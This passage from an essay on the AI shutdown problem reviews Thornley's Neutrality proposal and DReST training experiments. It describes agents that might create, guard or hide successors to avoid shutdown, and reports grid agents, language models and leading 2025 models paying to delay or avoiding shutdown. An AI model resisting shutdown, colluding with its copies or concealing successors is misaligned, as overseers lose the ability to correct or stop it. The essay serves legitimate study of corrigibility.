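The paperclip agent might also create other agents, simply because more workers make more paperclips, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI agent to make another is to copy its own parameters, and the copy will then be neutral too. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would have to change those parameters without damaging the copy's abilities. That would probably require training, so the original agent would face the problem of getting the new one to do what it wanted. He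 also expects people to find it easier to watch for the creation of non-neutral agents than for every possible kind of resistance.

This is a good argument about agents that build their own successors. But an agent that needs a helper might download or rent someone else's model, which may not be neutral. Outsiders could exploit this by offering such a helper that does slightly better work at every run length, since a neutral agent with no other objection would have to accept it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley expects that developers will have to train agents, as a separate goal, to create only successors that accept correction.

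Exact copies cause a different problem. Neutrality makes each copy neutral about when it is shut down, but not about when the others are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people leave a copy running, in which case it will make two paperclips. The original can raise this chance to 90% by giving up one paperclip to guard the copy. Guarding gives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 paperclips on average, and not guarding gives 0.2. If the original cares about paperclips whenever they are made, these averages don't depend on how long it runs, so Neutrality requires it to guard the copy. The copy may have the same reason to guard the original, so two agents that would each allow their own shutdown could keep each other running.

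Developers can largely prevent this by using one signal that shuts down every copy at once. The original then can't extend a copy's run without extending its own, so for any given length of its own run, it gains nothing by guarding the copies. The problem returns if people want to shut down only some of the copies.

*The Shutdown Problem* suggests another remedy: training agents not to care about anything that happens after their own shutdown. Whether a successor resists shutdown matters mainly once people want to turn it off, and by then the original expects to be off too. In the guarding example, suppose the copy makes its paperclips after a short run of the original would have ended. Guarding then loses one paperclip in a short run and still gives 0.8 in a long one, so its total is −0.2, compared with 0.2 for not guarding. An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights therefore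 doesn't guard the copy. But if the copy would make three paperclips instead of two, the totals are 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent guards it. The remedy also has a drawback for users, who would often want an agent to care whether its work holds up after it is turned off.

An agent might also hide its successors. As Greenblatt's comment on *The Shutdown Problem* implies, concealment isn't dominated if it also benefits the agent when the agent survives.

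Whether an agent has a reason to hide a successor it makes depends on how people respond when they find one. If they delete an unwanted successor but leave its maker running, the maker loses by working openly even if it runs for a long time, so it may have a reason to hide the successor. If people always shut down the maker too, a maker that works openly and is still running later can infer that nobody objected and that its successor is safe, so hiding the successor would have gained it nothing. A policy of shutting down the maker can therefore remove a motive for secrecy, even though the prospect of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent. But if the agent cares about what happens after its own shutdown, hiding the successor could still benefit it if it is shut down early, because the successor might survive and keep working.

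## What trained agents have done

The arguments so far concern agents that follow a rule exactly, but training may produce agents that follow it only approximately. Researchers have trained small agents to choose at random between run lengths, as POST requires. They have also tested whether some of these agents refuse to give anything up to delay shutdown, as Neutrality requires.

### A reward that discourages repetition

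Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. If long runs pay better than short ones, the agent usually ends up choosing the long run every time. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, published in December 2025, Thornley and four colleagues use a reward designed to prevent this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same game for a series of rounds. Its reward for collecting a coin is

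λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current round, N is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The coin is worth c, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of lengths that offer more coins. The other factor shrinks whenever the agent repeats a length.

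Suppose there are two possible run lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. It earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if it repeats the first run's length and 1.05 if it switches. After ten long runs in a row, another long run would earn about 0.59 and a short one 1.69.

The trainers make every round look the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between lengths and must use the same probabilities each time. Over two rounds, an agent that always takes the long run earns 1.95, while one that tosses a fair coin averages slightly more than 2. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of two or more rounds, the best policy gives every length the same probability and does as well as possible within each.

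The penalty needs tuning. With λ at 0.5, an agent that had taken the long run 63 times in a row would receive a reward of about three billion for taking a short one. Rewards that large make training unstable, and the researchers capped them at 5 when they compared settings.

### What the two scores measure

The Neutrality score measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 75–25 split 0.81 and a 90–10 split 0.47. The name is confusing because the score reflects how well an agent satisfies part of POST. An agent could score 1 and still violate the Neutrality condition by giving something up to change the odds of shutdown.

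The Usefulness score measures the fraction of available coins an agent collects, given the run length it chose. It therefore leaves out any coins a longer run would have added, which is Thorstad's objection.

### Agents in small grids

In the main experiment of the 2025 study, an agent moves around a small grid for four timesteps, or eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 3 if it does. Agents trained in the ordinary way nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time and took the best coin available either way.

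Cullen and colleagues moved from lookup tables to neural networks in 2026. They trained each agent on 976 grids and tested it on 200 others with designs it had never seen. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Agents | Reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on one grid | Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Trained and tested on one grid | DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |
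| PPO, unseen grids | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, unseen grids | DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, unseen grids | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, unseen grids | DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The 2025 study shows that DReST can produce random choice, but its evidence for preferential gaps is indirect. To show a gap, a single agent would have to prefer a long run with a coin worth 2 to a long run with a coin worth 1, and choose at random between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. The researchers trained a separate agent for each grid, so no agent made all these choices. The 2026 agents come closer to showing a gap, because each of them chose fairly randomly across many grids with different coins.

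In real tasks, trainers will rarely know m, the best possible result at each length, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough. But an agent that picks the same length 89% of the time also scores 0.5. The researchers think even that little randomness would be enough, because an agent content to leave the length to chance at uneven odds has no reason to spend resources making them more uneven.

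On unseen grids, DReST agents scored 11% higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents when trained with PPO and 17% higher when trained with A2C, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The first version of the paper gave 18% for A2C, though the average scores are the same. Ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that random choice keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely. DReST didn't slow learning much, since its agents passed the ordinary agents' test score within the first 10 million of 100 million training steps.

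An agent with a higher Usefulness score can collect fewer coins. Suppose a grid offers 2 coins in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that scores 0.667 and always takes the long run collects about 2.7 coins on average. An agent that scores 0.742 at each length and takes each run half the time collects about 2.2.

### Language models that could pay to stay on

The experiments with language models come closer to the shutdown problem. For the October 2026 version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues wrote 2,048 training prompts, each describing a task such as analyzing a dataset for an economist. In one prompt, the model can shut down after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 timesteps with an analysis that scores 9 or 7. DReST trains the model to choose at random between the analyses that score 5 and 9, the best available at each shutdown time.

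The main test has 500 prompts of a kind the models had not trained on. In these prompts, the time of shutdown is uncertain, and the model can give something up to change the odds. In this example, it would give up time to work on a script that manages its own runtime.

| Option | Score if shut down at 60,000 | Score if shut down at 110,000 | Chance of later shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
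| Do nothing | 3 | 9 | 35% | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 1 | 7 | 75% | 5.50 |

This choice has the same structure as the paperclip agent's choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. Writing the script lowers the score by 2 at each length but raises the expected score, so a neutral model would never write it. The researchers compared DReST with ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards a model in proportion to its score. They later added 300 prompts on which accepting the lower score at each length raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6.

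| Model | Neutrality score, ordinary → DReST | Pays on main test, ordinary → DReST | Pays when the gain is small, ordinary → DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

DReST taught the models to choose at random between lengths. The researchers estimated the Neutrality score from eight answers per prompt, so even a model that chose each length with equal probability would average only about 0.90. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

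The effect on paying is much weaker. The rate fell by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 when the gain was small, but all four models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. Granite's figures are the least certain because the researchers excluded answers that hit a length limit before reaching a decision, which made up as much as 12% of its answers on one test.

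### What changed between versions

Earlier versions of the paper looked more encouraging. The first, in April 2026, covered one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which could influence a human overseer to run for longer. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST.

In the version Cullen and colleagues posted in June, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, paying was the more likely choice on almost no prompts. But the trained Llama model had also become reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at each length, even though Neutrality requires it to influence shutdown in those cases.

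In October the researchers announced that some of these results were partly due to the order of the options. If refusal tends to come first in a list, for example, a model that has learned to favor the first option will seem to have learned to refuse. They reran the experiments with larger models, randomized the order, and had the models reason briefly before answering. The main comparison was now with ordinarily fine-tuned models instead of untrained ones. The October figures supersede the June ones, but because so many things changed at once, the published figures don't show how much of the June effect came from option order.

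### Whether the models learned more than randomness

Erratic answering could explain part of the fall in how often the trained models paid, because it would move their rate from 90% towards 50%. Cullen and colleagues give several reasons to think something else contributed. On the small-gain prompts, Qwen paid 45% of the time, and erratic answering alone can't take the rate below 50%. (Granite's 48% is too close to 50% to add much.) When paying lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, the trained models paid only 3% to 8% of the time. The researchers also raised the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature to make its answers more random, and up to a temperature of 1.6 this changed how often it paid by at most about two percentage points. But no temperature they tried made its choices between run lengths as random as DReST did, so they couldn't compare DReST with an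 equally random alternative.

The models' behavior still differs from Neutrality. A neutral agent ignores how much it would gain from a longer run, but DReST had its largest effect when that gain was small. The researchers wrote the small-gain test because they had noticed this pattern in the main test. The training seems to have produced a mild reluctance that a large enough gain outweighs. An agent might gain far more from avoiding a real shutdown than half a point on a ten-point scale.

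The wording of the prompts may also matter. They include advice to "consider what you actually want" as well as work through the arithmetic, which a deployed agent wouldn't usually get. They also describe a task that someone will score and contain nothing against extending the run, so a model that pays may just be trying to do the task well.

### The premises these results reach

The tests mainly bear on two steps of Thornley's argument. Developers can train agents to choose at random between lengths, at least in grids and written choices. The other premises in the derivation of Neutrality, above all ILPACS, determine whether these agents also refuse to give up something they value to shift the odds. Models that choose at random but still make that trade probably violate ILPACS.

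Among the four models, the ones that chose more randomly didn't refuse to pay more often. Granite had the lowest Neutrality score and paid least often on the main test, while gpt-oss-20b had the highest score and still paid 75% of the time. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Thornley expects ILPACS to hold for competent agents, which these small models may not be. But for now, developers who want Neutrality should test for it directly, and may also have to train for it directly.

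The prompts assume the remaining premises. They state that influencing shutdown has a cost, so they can't show whether real resistance always has one. They also give both lengths a substantial probability, so they don't show what a model does when it assigns one length zero probability. They offer only two lotteries at a time, so they don't test Maximality on larger menus.

Each prompt also presents a single choice with every probability stated. None takes a model through a souring money pump or presents an unexpected offer after the model has chosen. Researchers could write such sequences in the same format and vary whether the model sees a record of the options it has turned down.

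The tests don't include an adversary either, but one control presents the same kind of choice as the thief who pays the paperclip agent to resist shutdown. In that control, making later shutdown more likely raises the score at one or both lengths and lowers it at neither. The DReST models made later shutdown more likely in 95% to 100% of answers, as Neutrality requires. Ordinarily trained models did so just as often, so DReST didn't create this weakness, but it offered almost no protection against it.

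### From written choices to working agents

These language models have roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and they only stated what they would do. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that carry out tasks, including tasks from Terminal-Bench, which are done through a computer's command line.

*ShutdownMod* already includes shutdown requests in Terminal-Bench tasks. On average, agents failed to comply with 1.7% of direct requests to stop and 6.4% of notices of a scheduled shutdown, with the latter rate ranging from zero to about 17% depending on the model. By ordinary statistical standards, showing that DReST had halved these averages would take roughly 700 to 3,000 runs each for models trained with DReST and models trained without it. Those runs would still measure only whether agents comply once a request has arrived, whereas Neutrality is meant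 to stop an agent from making sacrifices beforehand to prevent one.

Such a test should also include simpler remedies, such as telling the model to allow shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models of 2025 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving math problems. Telling them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. DReST would be most valuable for a model like Grok 4, which kept resisting despite the instruction, or for one that obeys it only while the stakes are low. Cullen and colleagues also plan to compare how well POST and other trained conditions carry over to new situations, which would test Thornley's expectation that a pattern as simple as POST is easier to instill.
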